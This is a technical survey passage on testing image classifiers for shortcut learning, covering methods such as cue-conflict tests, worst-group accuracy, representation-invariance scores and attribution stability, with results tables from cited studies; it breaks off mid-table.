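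The cited paper supports a narrower claim, about i.i.d. test images only. The out-of-distribution tests that Geirhos and colleagues recommend also use only the model's outputs, yet they can expose a shortcut. The network's predictions revealed the location shortcut without any inspection of activations.

Stable predictions can fail to show which features a model uses because of the choice of test images as well as the score. Plain accuracy also measures only a model's outputs, but on photographs of cows on beaches it would distinguish a model that relies on the background from one that relies on shape.

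If a transformation leaves both the shortcut cue and the core feature unchanged, a perfect stability score can't show which of them the model uses. If the two also coincide on every test image, no other calculation on the model's outputs can show it either.

### Underspecification

The same ambiguity arises during training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on data held back from training. Which model the developer gets may depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting values.

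Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and compared their accuracy on several sets of images. These included images with four distortions from ImageNet-C at its highest severity, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
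| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on standard images, but their accuracy differed far more on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on standard images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted images. None of these four distortions is geometric, so the results do not show how much the copies would differ under rotation.

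Copies with nearly equal accuracy also made different predictions. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16 per cent of the standard images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images. Real networks therefore support the weaker claim from the cow example, that models can have nearly equal scores without identical outputs.

Reliance on a shortcut can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, again changing only the random seeds. All the versions matched human judgements about equally well. But when the sentences mentioned professions, the correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Testing one version for a shortcut therefore doesn't show whether another version from the same training procedure uses it.

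Requiring stable predictions under rotation excludes models whose predictions change, but the background model and the shape model both remain. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which examine a model's outputs on inputs designed to check a particular requirement. A rotation test is a stress test for stability, so it does not show whether a model relies on shape.

They also distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut improves accuracy on the usual data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that isn't in the picture. A model that ignored the ink would then be less accurate on those pictures. When cows are clearly visible, a model can recognise them by shape alone, so ignoring the grass would not reduce accuracy.

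Some formal definitions cover only the first situation. Tanaka and colleagues call a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks. If shape always determines the answer in the training set, grass adds no information and so would not count as spurious, although a model could still rely on it.

### Data alone do not identify the core feature

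Even images on which the cues disagree leave one question open. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, examined whether a learner can work out from images and labels alone which features will remain reliable. One of their examples, applied to coloured digits with two possible labels, has these proportions:

| Which features match the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
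| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly this table:

- The label depends on shape and matches it 75 per cent of the time. Colour follows the label, matching it in 80 per cent of one half of the data and 90 per cent of the other.
- The label depends on colour and matches it 85 per cent of the time. Shape follows the label, matching it in 80 per cent of one half and 70 per cent of the other.

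A model that relies on colour will fail in the first process when the link between colour and label changes, while a model that relies on shape is at risk in the second. A learner can't tell from the combined data alone which process produced them. Lin, Tan and colleagues prove more generally that another process with different reliable features could always have generated the same data.

In their experiments, EIIL, a method that tries to divide the data into groups by itself, reached 67 per cent accuracy on new data when shape was the reliable feature but only 18 per cent when colour was. IRM, which is given the correct division, reached 66 and 85 per cent respectively.

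The theorem is about learning from data. Testing a finished model is easier in one respect, because the tester can use its predictions on the 32.5 per cent of these images where shape and colour disagree to find out which of the two it follows. The tester must still know how the labels were produced to decide which one the model should follow.

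## Testing outputs for shortcuts by changing the suspected cue

Rotation leaves both the colour of the ground and the shape of the animal unchanged. A test that changes only one of the two can distinguish the background model from the shape model using nothing but their predictions. It has four steps:

1. Name the feature that the model should use and the rival cue that it may be using instead. Here these are the animal's shape and the colour of the ground.
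2. Change the cue and keep the object, for example by putting the cow on sand. The prediction should stay the same.
3. Change the object and keep the cue, for example by replacing the cow with a camel on the same grass. The prediction should change.
4. Compare the results. A model that relies on the background does the opposite of what it should in both tests.

The third step is necessary because a model that ignores the image altogether passes the second.

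Suppose a tester swaps the background in all 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, so that 95 per cent of the cows now stand on sand and 95 per cent of the camels on grass. The shape model makes the same mistakes as before, and both models' confidence stays at 0.95.

| | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original backgrounds | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy, swapped backgrounds | 5% | 95% |
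| Accuracy drop | 90 points | 0 points |
| Flip rate | 100% | 0% |
| EI | 0 | 0.95 |
| Softmax G-EED | 0.495 nats | 0 nats |

These scores were identical for the two models under rotation. They now differ, even the ones that need no labels, because this transformation changes the cue.

Editing isn't always necessary, because the 50 photographs with unusual backgrounds in the original collection already separate the two models.

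### Worst-group accuracy

Sorting the photographs by class and background gives four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups. The table is based on the assumption that the shape model makes one mistake in each of the two small groups.

| Group | Photographs | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 95% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 96% |
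| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 96% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 95% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 95% |

The smallest groups usually matter most, so the measured accuracy can be very uncertain. With 25 photographs, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 13 per cent for a model that gets none right and from 80 to 99 per cent for a model that gets 24 right. A sample of this size is enough to tell these two models apart, but not to tell an accuracy of 85 per cent from one of 95 per cent. When there are many small groups, the lowest measured accuracy also tends to underestimate that group's true accuracy, because a group often scores lowest partly by chance.

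Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built groups that combine background with geometry. In ImageNet photographs, the object usually sits near the centre and fills about half of the frame. The researchers cut out each object, filled the hole with software that paints in a plausible background, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes. It went in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or on one from another photograph. This gives 12 groups. A standard ResNet-50, which gets 76.1 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, had these accuracies:

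| Width of the object in a 224-pixel image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Worst-group accuracy is therefore 7 per cent. Position made little difference to this network, but the effect of size depended strongly on the background. When the width of a centred object was halved, the network lost 41 per cent of its accuracy on the object's own background and 81 per cent on a random one. A rescaling test that leaves objects in their usual surroundings would therefore understate how badly the network recognises small objects.

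Better average accuracy did not help in the worst group. A ResNet-50 trained with more heavily altered images classified 80.3 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 4.5 per cent of the images in that group.

A fair test of the background's effect compares two edited images, one with the object pasted onto its own background and one with it pasted onto a random background. Even for the largest objects, accuracy on their own backgrounds was 10 points lower than on ordinary images, because of the editing and the smaller object size. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by a further 19 points. The cut-outs are rectangles because automatic outlines were poor for some objects, so each cut-out includes a little of the object's original background.

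### Finding out why accuracy fell

A model may do worse on a new background for reasons other than a shortcut. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) makes this objection to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into those with easy and hard backgrounds. In their test, a version of CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones, a difference that looks like reliance on the background.

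They then used an attribution map, which marks the image regions that influence a prediction, to sort the errors. The background accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3 per cent on hard ones, which explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two sets. Many of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. These percentages could be wrong if the attribution map misidentifies the regions that influenced a prediction.

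Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then made 11 more versions of each of these 33,000 images, for a total of 396,000. The table shows their results averaged over 18 CLIP-style models.

| Change | Accuracy | Errors attributed to the background |
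|---|---|---|
| New background only | 59% | 18% |
| New background and crop | 60% | 16% |
| New background and horizontal flip | 58% | 16% |
| New background and translation | 58% | 16% |
| New background and rotation | 51% | 18% |
| New background and vertical flip | 43% | 17% |
| New background and scale | 31% | 35% |
| New background and viewpoint | 30% | 20% |

Agarwal and colleagues call scale the most challenging change, although average accuracy was slightly lower for changes in viewpoint. Scale stands out because it doubled the share of errors attributed to the background. This fits the ResNet-50 results, in which a random background hurt predictions most when objects were small.

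They conclude that errors after a change of viewpoint reflect a general lack of robustness, since the background's share of errors hardly rose. But the total number of errors did rise, and errors attributed to the background went from about 8 per cent of all images with a new background alone to 14 per cent with a new viewpoint and 24 per cent with a new scale. Viewpoint therefore seems to increase reliance on the background too, though less than scale does.

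The model's wrong answers are a simpler way to identify the cue it relies on. If a model with many classes classifies a cow on sand as a camel, the background is a likely cause, but if it predicts "ox", the cause is probably something else. A tester can count how often the prediction matches the class that the cue suggests, without any attribution map.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this count in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a faint texture over each photograph in CIFAR-10, with one texture for each of the ten classes. During training, the texture matched the object's class with a fixed probability. They trained simple classifiers on raw pixels and on the activations of six pretrained networks, then tested them on images like those used in training and on images whose texture did not match the object's class.

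| Texture matches the class in training | Accuracy, images like the training set | Accuracy, conflicting images | Conflicting images labelled by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (chance) | 58% | 57% | 5% |
| 50% | 84% | 51% | 18% |
| 75% | 91% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% | 86% |

A developer who looked only at the first column of results would choose the classifier that relies most on the shortcut.

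Two of the classifiers resemble the invented cow and camel models. Both used activations from the same vision transformer. The first was trained on images whose textures matched half of the time, and the second on degraded photographs whose textures always matched. They classified 89.4 and 89.1 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but on conflicting images the first was right 72.5 per cent of the time and the second 3.7 per cent.

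A model that passes a shortcut test may fail it after further training. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on images where texture predicted the class no better than chance, and these networks classified 30.5 per cent of conflicting images correctly. After one more pass through data in which texture strongly predicted the class, they got only 4.7 per cent right. After 48 passes they got none right and followed the texture every time. The test therefore needs to be repeated after fine-tuning.

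### Testing the object and the cue separately

A tester can also show each cue alone instead of setting the two against each other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) measures accuracy on images that contain only the object and on images that contain only the shortcut, then subtracts the second from the first to get a value called foreground preference. The value is positive if the model does better with the object and negative if it does better with the shortcut.

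For the cows and camels, the tester would show the model each animal on a neutral grey background, as well as landscapes without an animal. For an empty pasture, "cow" counts as correct. The table adds a third model, which classifies by the background when it is green or sandy and by the animal's shape only when the background is neutral.

| Model | Animal on grey | Empty landscape | Foreground preference | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds |
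|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 50% | 100% | −50 points | 5% |
| Shape | 95% | 50% | +45 points | 95% |
| Background first, then shape | 95% | 100% | −5 points | 5% |

The third model can use both cues, so its foreground preference is close to zero, but its predictions follow the background whenever the two disagree. Testing each cue alone shows which cues a model can use, but finding out which one it follows when both are present requires a test where they conflict. A report should also give the two accuracies behind a foreground preference, since the preference can rise either because the model got better at using the object or because it got worse at using the shortcut.

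Dembinsky and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, ResNet18, on pictures of clothes pasted onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that tended to appear with each kind of garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of training images.

The network did better with the coloured square alone than with the garment alone at all three correlation strengths. With backgrounds and colour casts, it relied mostly on the garment at 50 per cent, but its reliance on the shortcut grew as the correlation rose to 95 per cent. A network can therefore learn a shortcut from a weak correlation if the cue is easy to detect.

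### The dispute over conflict and suppression

The best-known conflict test comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019). They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of a second. The set contains 1,280 images from 16 classes. The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two:

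shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

People mostly chose the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a general texture bias.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the test:

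- The transferred textures include colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches the "texture" may rest on something else.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it a larger area than the shape.
- The people in the study answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second objection. Removing the texture from the background but not the object consistently and substantially raised the shape scores of 86 networks. The networks had not changed, so the score depends partly on how the images are made.

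Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conflict test measures which cue stands out more, which may not be the cue a model needs on normal images. They therefore suppress one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They disrupt shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for the overall outline and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They smooth away texture with a filter that keeps strong edges, and remove colour by converting the image to greyscale. They showed 800 images to 20 people and a range of networks. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

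| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. With better training, ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy under this disruption, which suggests that the network's design isn't the only cause of the weakness.

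Comparisons between the columns are less reliable because smoothing suppresses texture less than shuffling suppresses shape. By the study's measures, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling in a 6 by 6 grid left about 18 per cent of the shape. This difference may explain part of the gap between 80 and 28 per cent. Comparisons within a column are safer. When texture is smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 loses 20 per cent of its accuracy, while people lose 2 per cent. Shuffling also creates hard edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

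Suppressing a cue can also fail to reveal that a model relies on it. The third model in the cow and camel table would keep its 95 per cent accuracy if a tester replaced every background with grey, because it would switch to shape. The tester would need images in which shape and background conflict to see that the model normally follows the background.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches. They object that the shape-bias score is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent. The score is also calculated from a limited set of classes, which can hide a network's actual top prediction. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, convolutional networks named the shape in only 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21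 per cent. People often couldn't recognise the textures either, and their agreement on them was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The replacement test shows clean shapes and textures in separate images and scores how highly the network ranks the right class for each. A baseline ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original conflict images and 0.49 on the new ones, which is close to even. But the shapes come from classes such as clocks and the textures from classes such as strawberries, so the test measures how well a network can use each cue, not which cue it follows when the two disagree.

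The later work makes the claim of a general texture bias hard to defend, but putting a suspected cue in conflict with the object is still the most direct test for a specific shortcut, provided that both are easy to recognise. A suppression test then shows how much accuracy the model would lose if the cue disappeared.

The cues a network relies on also depend on the kind of image it was trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. A rotation test would not reveal either tendency. Nor is either necessarily a shortcut, since a ploughed field may be recognisable mainly by its texture.

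### Editing artefacts and cues that overlap the object

An edit can add new cues while removing old ones. Pasting leaves visible edges, and an image-editing model may redraw part of the animal. Moving each cow to a different pasture controls for this. If accuracy falls as much as it does on sand, the editing caused the drop.

Removing an object can also leave a hole with the same shape. In one of their training methods, Dembinsky and colleagues cover the garment with a circle to hide its outline, but in their shortcut-only test images they fill the garment's region with the average background colour. If that region follows the outline exactly, the network could still recognise a grey shirt-shaped patch, and its accuracy on these images would overstate how much it relies on the shortcut.

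Natural photographs avoid these problems. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) sorted the images in each class by how strongly they showed a spurious cue, such as water in pictures of otters. The difference in accuracy between the top and the bottom of the ranking measures how much a model relies on the cue. All 89 models they tested on ImageNet did worse overall when the cues were weak or absent.

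However, natural photographs differ in several ways at once. Otters on land may also be further from the camera or in unusual poses, so a gap in accuracy does not isolate the effect of the water. In some classes, accuracy was higher without the cue because the cue was more strongly linked to another class. Many of the images with strong cues in those classes were mislabelled or showed several objects.

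Some cues can't be removed by cutting away the background. A colour cast also covers the garment, so an image that shows only the garment still contains the cast unless the tester recolours it. For the same reason, training on garments without their surroundings helped less against colour casts than against coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Testing is easier than training here, because a tester who can add the cue artificially can give each image a random colour cast. This breaks the link between the cast and the class without separating the cast from the garment.

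### Cues nobody suspected

The procedure starts with a named cue, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of. The rankings help because they start from patterns that a network has learned. A person looks at the images that activate each pattern most and decides whether the pattern belongs to the object. Across ImageNet, Wang and colleagues had people review 5,000 pairs of a class and a pattern, and the reviewers judged 630 of them spurious, including human hands in pictures of rhinoceros beetles. In CelebA, whose known spurious cue is gender, the method also pointed to skin colour.

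This test works only for cues that people can see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 networks that turn images into internal representations. A simple classifier could often predict from these representations how strongly an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized, with accuracy above 80 per cent for networks trained on images and text. Some of the changes were too subtle for people to notice.

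The researchers then tested whether these traces affect recognition. They labelled each test image by finding the most similar training images, and varied the compression in three ways:

- When all the training images had a different compression setting from the test image, accuracy fell only slightly. This is how most robustness tests work.
- When only the training images of the right class shared the test image's setting, the trace helped the model.
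- When only the training images of the wrong classes shared it, accuracy fell sharply for the most sensitive networks.

The usual test did not detect the problem because it changed the cue for every class at once. The third arrangement is a conflict test, in which the object indicates one class and the compression indicates the others.

The type of camera had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. They then gave each network a photograph and asked it to find the one of the same object or scene taken with the other type of camera. One network's accuracy was almost perfect when the wrong candidates also came from the other type of camera, but fell below 85 per cent when they came from the same type as the given photograph.

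*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) attributes vision models' sensitivity to processing and camera settings to training data in which those settings happen to correlate with the content of the pictures. To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-50 on versions of ImageNet that varied in how closely the compression setting correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more sensitive the network became and the more accuracy it lost when the settings changed. Changes to training that made an ordinary ResNet-50 less sensitive also raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent.

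Computer-generated pictures don't solve the problem. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, networks trained on images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same settings, were about as sensitive as those trained on real photographs. The paper suggests that the generator had copied the traces from its training data. A tester who uses generated backgrounds may therefore be adding invisible cues.

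## Checking internal representations and explanations

Testing a model's outputs for shortcuts works when somebody can name the suspected cue and change it. A tester with access to the model's activations can also measure how the representation responds when the image rotates or shifts, or compute an explanation, such as an attribution map. Both describe what happens before the model answers, but, much like stability scores, they don't show which features the answer depends on unless the tester also changes something inside the model and checks whether the prediction changes.

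### How SEIS scores a layer

Lin and colleagues designed SEIS (Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores) to find out whether a layer keeps, rearranges or loses spatial information when the image changes. It needs no labels, and the tester doesn't have to specify how the activations should change. The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of images and on a transformed copy of each, and record one layer's activations both times.
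2. Arrange each set of activations as a table with one row per position in the layer and one column for each combination of image and channel. A channel holds the responses of one filter. With 50 images, 100 channels and a grid of 8 by 8 positions, each table has 64 rows and 5,000 columns.
3. Reduce each table by singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the spatial patterns that account for most of the variation. SEIS keeps enough patterns to explain 99 per cent of it, because the next step is unreliable when many patterns carry almost no information.
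4. Align the two reduced tables by canonical correlation analysis (CCA). This finds one set of weights for each table such that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the columns. It then finds further pairs of weights in the same way.
5. Compute the two scores from these pairs.

If ρ is the correlation for a pair, and w and v are its two sets of weights, then:

equivariance score = average of ρ over all pairs

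invariance score = average of ρ × |cosine similarity of w and v| over all pairs

Suppose one pair has a correlation of 0.9, but the information has moved to other positions, so the cosine similarity of the weights is only 0.2. The pair contributes 0.9 to the first average and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the second. If the layer had lost the information instead of moving it, both values would be low.

An implementation of the invariance score should convert both sets of weights back to positions in the layer before comparing them. The published formula compares them in the coordinates that SVD produces, which differ between the two tables. If a transformation only rearranged the positions, SVD would reduce both tables to the same numbers, apart from their signs, and the layer could look perfectly invariant.

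### What SEIS found in trained networks

To validate the invariance and equivariance scores, Lin and colleagues directly transformed one convolutional layer's activations for handwritten digits, so they knew what the result should be. Unchanged activations scored close to 1 on both measures. Shifts, rotations, rescaling and a combination of all three sharply lowered the invariance score but left the equivariance score above 0.85. Random data scored close to zero on both. This confirms that the scores respond correctly to known changes in the activations, but it doesn't test how a network responds to a transformed image.

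The experiment compared two versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. One was trained only on the usual images. The other was also trained on images with affine changes (rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 per cent and rescaling by up to 10 per cent).

| | Without affine changes in training | With affine changes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariance score, deeper layers | 0.45 | 0.62 |
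| Invariance score, deepest layer | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Training on transformed images raised both scores, so a layer can become more tolerant of a transformation without losing more spatial information. But the test used the same kinds of transformation as the training, so these results may reflect only partial invariance, as in the experiments of Azulay and Weiss.

In another experiment with ResNet-18, the equivariance score fell with depth from about 0.95, while the invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data.

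A model can have a low invariance score and still make stable predictions. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the score mostly stayed between 0.03 and 0.06, compared with 0.14 at the end of ResNet-101. But Lin and colleagues left out the class token, a separate set of activations from which such a transformer usually makes its prediction. A ResNet averages each channel over all positions just before the final layer, which removes many of the differences that lower the score.

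There is also little reason to expect SEIS to detect a shortcut, though these experiments don't test whether it can. It pools all the channels, so it does not record what each one responds to. In the cow example, one filter might respond to grass and another to the outline of a cow. When the photograph rotates, both response patterns rotate with it, so both can score equally well.

A network can also represent a shortcut invariantly. The quantum networks that learned to rely on the mark in the centre or corners of an image were exactly invariant by design.

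### Representation drift behind unchanged answers

*Same Answer, Different Representations* examines whether a vision-language model's internal representations can change greatly while its answer stays the same. Its main experiments use Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench. The researchers ran the test four times, with 3,500 images each time. They shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by 30 degrees either way, or printed a message such as "Answer is B" across them. The message always named an option the model had not chosen.

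Representation drift is the change in the model's internal activations when an image is altered. The table gives two measurements of it. The first is the cosine similarity between the activations for the original and altered images just before the model starts to answer an open question, where 1 means the same direction. The second uses the activations for an answer that the model writes freely, and gives the distance between the original and altered images as a share of the typical distance between two unrelated images.

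| Change | Flip rate | Similarity before answering | Drift in the written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6.2% | 0.989 | 4% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 0.963 | 9% |
| Text overlay | 19.2% | 0.866 | 78% |

Under translation, the representation hardly changed, and even under rotation it stayed much closer to the original than to an unrelated image. The most striking result therefore comes from the text overlays. Citing this study as evidence that geometric stability hides large internal changes overstates what it found.

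The drift figures also average over all copies, including those on which the answer changed. This probably doesn't explain the 78 per cent, because about four in five answers stayed the same under the overlay. Even if every changed answer had drifted as far as an unrelated image, the unchanged ones would still average about 72 per cent. A bigger problem is that the measurement counts new wording in a freely written answer as drift, even when the model still prefers the same option.

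The pattern varies between models. In Gemma-3-4B, the drift in the written answer was about 20 per cent for rotation and 18 per cent for text overlays, so rotation moved the representation slightly more. The larger Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than the 4B version (53 versus 47 per cent) but less stable, with a flip rate under rotation of 25.9 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the 4B version.

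Drift can be a correct response to a changed image. An overlay adds new content, and a model that can read should represent that content even if it then ignores the instruction. An equivariant layer's output also has to change when the image rotates. A tester would have to show that drift makes later errors more likely before calling it harmful. *Same Answer, Different Representations* describes its analysis as diagnostic and does not trace what causes the drift.

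Checks of internal representations also depend on the measure used. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, cites evidence that a common similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can change substantially while a model's behaviour stays much the same. The paper measures whether two random halves of a representation's features produce the same similarities between inputs. Despite its title, it does not study rotated or shifted images. DINOv2 ranked in the bottom quarter of 170 vision models on this measure for five of six datasets, although its features work well on new tasks. Expressing one representation in different coordinates lowered the stability score from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA stayed at 1.

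### Stable explanations

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested whether attribution maps stay the same when the image changes slightly. They compared two maps only if the model predicted the same class for both images. Without this filter, the maps might differ only because they explain different predictions.

They rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or compressed them. They then compared each pair of maps in three ways: by overall visual similarity, by the rank correlation between the influence scores, and by the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring values. These are the results for ImageNet photographs, averaged over four networks:

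| Attribution method | Visual similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The researchers rescaled the published rank correlations so that 0.5 means no relation, which makes them look higher. The 0.60 they report for Integrated Gradients corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.21, which is weak.

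Grad-CAM was the most stable method, but this may be because its maps are coarse. In a typical convolutional network it scores a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide, while Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP score individual pixels. The researchers compared the maps for the original and transformed images without first undoing the rotation or shift. A rotation of 15 degrees moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, which is less than one Grad-CAM cell but enough to ruin a pixel-by-pixel match. A map that correctly moved with an object would therefore be scored as less stable. The same problem affects the finding that geometric changes disturb explanations more than changes in noise or brightness do.

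The figures for how many pairs passed the filter are also unreliable. One table gives an average of 63 per cent for ImageNet, but the highest rates listed for the five changes would allow an average of at most 41 per cent.

The filter is worth using in any comparison of explanations. But as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out, a stable explanation can still be wrong. It can also be a correct explanation of a bad rule. An accurate map for the background model would highlight the grass in all four orientations and get a high stability score once the maps were rotated back. The shortcut is visible from which part of the image the map highlights, but the stability score doesn't measure that.

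### Removing patches from a vision transformer

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) measure how much each part of a photograph influences a model's prediction. The transformers divide each photograph into 196 patches and turn each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. The researchers remove one token, run the model again and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They repeat this for every token to produce a map of influence.

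Older methods cover part of the image with grey or black, and a network may react to the covering itself. In one example, a convolutional network labelled a partly covered panda "soccer ball". Transformers can leave out the tokens for that part of the image, so nothing has to cover it.

Kang and colleagues then use a hand-drawn bounding box around the object. Their maximum token spuriosity index divides the largest influence of any patch outside the box by the largest influence of any patch inside it. If removing the most important patch of a cow lowers the probability of "cow" by 0.10, and removing the most important patch of grass lowers it by 0.15, the index is 1.5. They treat a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. A second index compares the average influences.

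The three transformers tested had the same design but different training. One learned from labelled images, while DINO and MAE first learned from unlabelled ones.

| Training | Images that all three models classified correctly | Images that at least one model misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The values are averages of the maximum index. Patches outside the box mattered more on the harder images, and DINO depended on them least. High scores also pointed to watermarks and to people in sports photographs. In breast scans, some highly influential patches lay outside the breast, for example in chest fat.

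Some high scores have causes other than shortcut learning. In pictures of rapeseed, the box sometimes covers a few plants and sometimes the whole field, so the same use of yellow flowers can count as spurious in one image and not in another. Small objects also raise the maximum index. If a ball covers one patch, the index compares that patch with the highest of 195 others, and the highest of many values tends to be large by chance. On correctly classified images, the model trained on labels had an average maximum index of 0.88 for the smallest objects and 0.51 for the largest. The index based on averages rose from 0.37 for the smallest objects to 0.64 for the largest.

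The method can also miss the shortcut in the cow example. If grass fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, and the prediction stays the same if the model relies only on whether most of the picture is green, so every patch has an influence of zero. Removing all the background patches at once would be a better test for this shortcut.

Kang and colleagues did not check the index against images with known spurious correlations, and they describe the bounding box as a stand-in for the core features. The index cannot locate a shortcut such as a colour cast, which has no specific location in the image.

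### The presence of a feature and its use

The most serious objection to inferring shortcuts from a model's representation is that the model can compute a feature and barely use it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed this with a ResNet-50 trained on a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which the background always matched the type of bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on images with mixed backgrounds, but it reached 94 per cent when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. It had learned features that identify the birds, but background features outweighed them in its predictions.

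In a harder test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a coat or a dress in its bottom half. The clothing determined the label, and in training the digit always matched the label. The network relied entirely on the digit and scored 0 per cent in the worst group, where the digit and clothing disagreed. Yet a simple classifier trained on the network's activations could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. Such a classifier was less accurate when the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are harder to learn. A feature that can be decoded from a network's activations may therefore have no effect on the network's answers.

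An invented example shows how the final layer can produce this. Suppose the last activations contain two numbers, one for shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and one for ground (+1 for grass, −1 for sand). The final layer multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "cow" if the total is positive.

| Weights in the final layer | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
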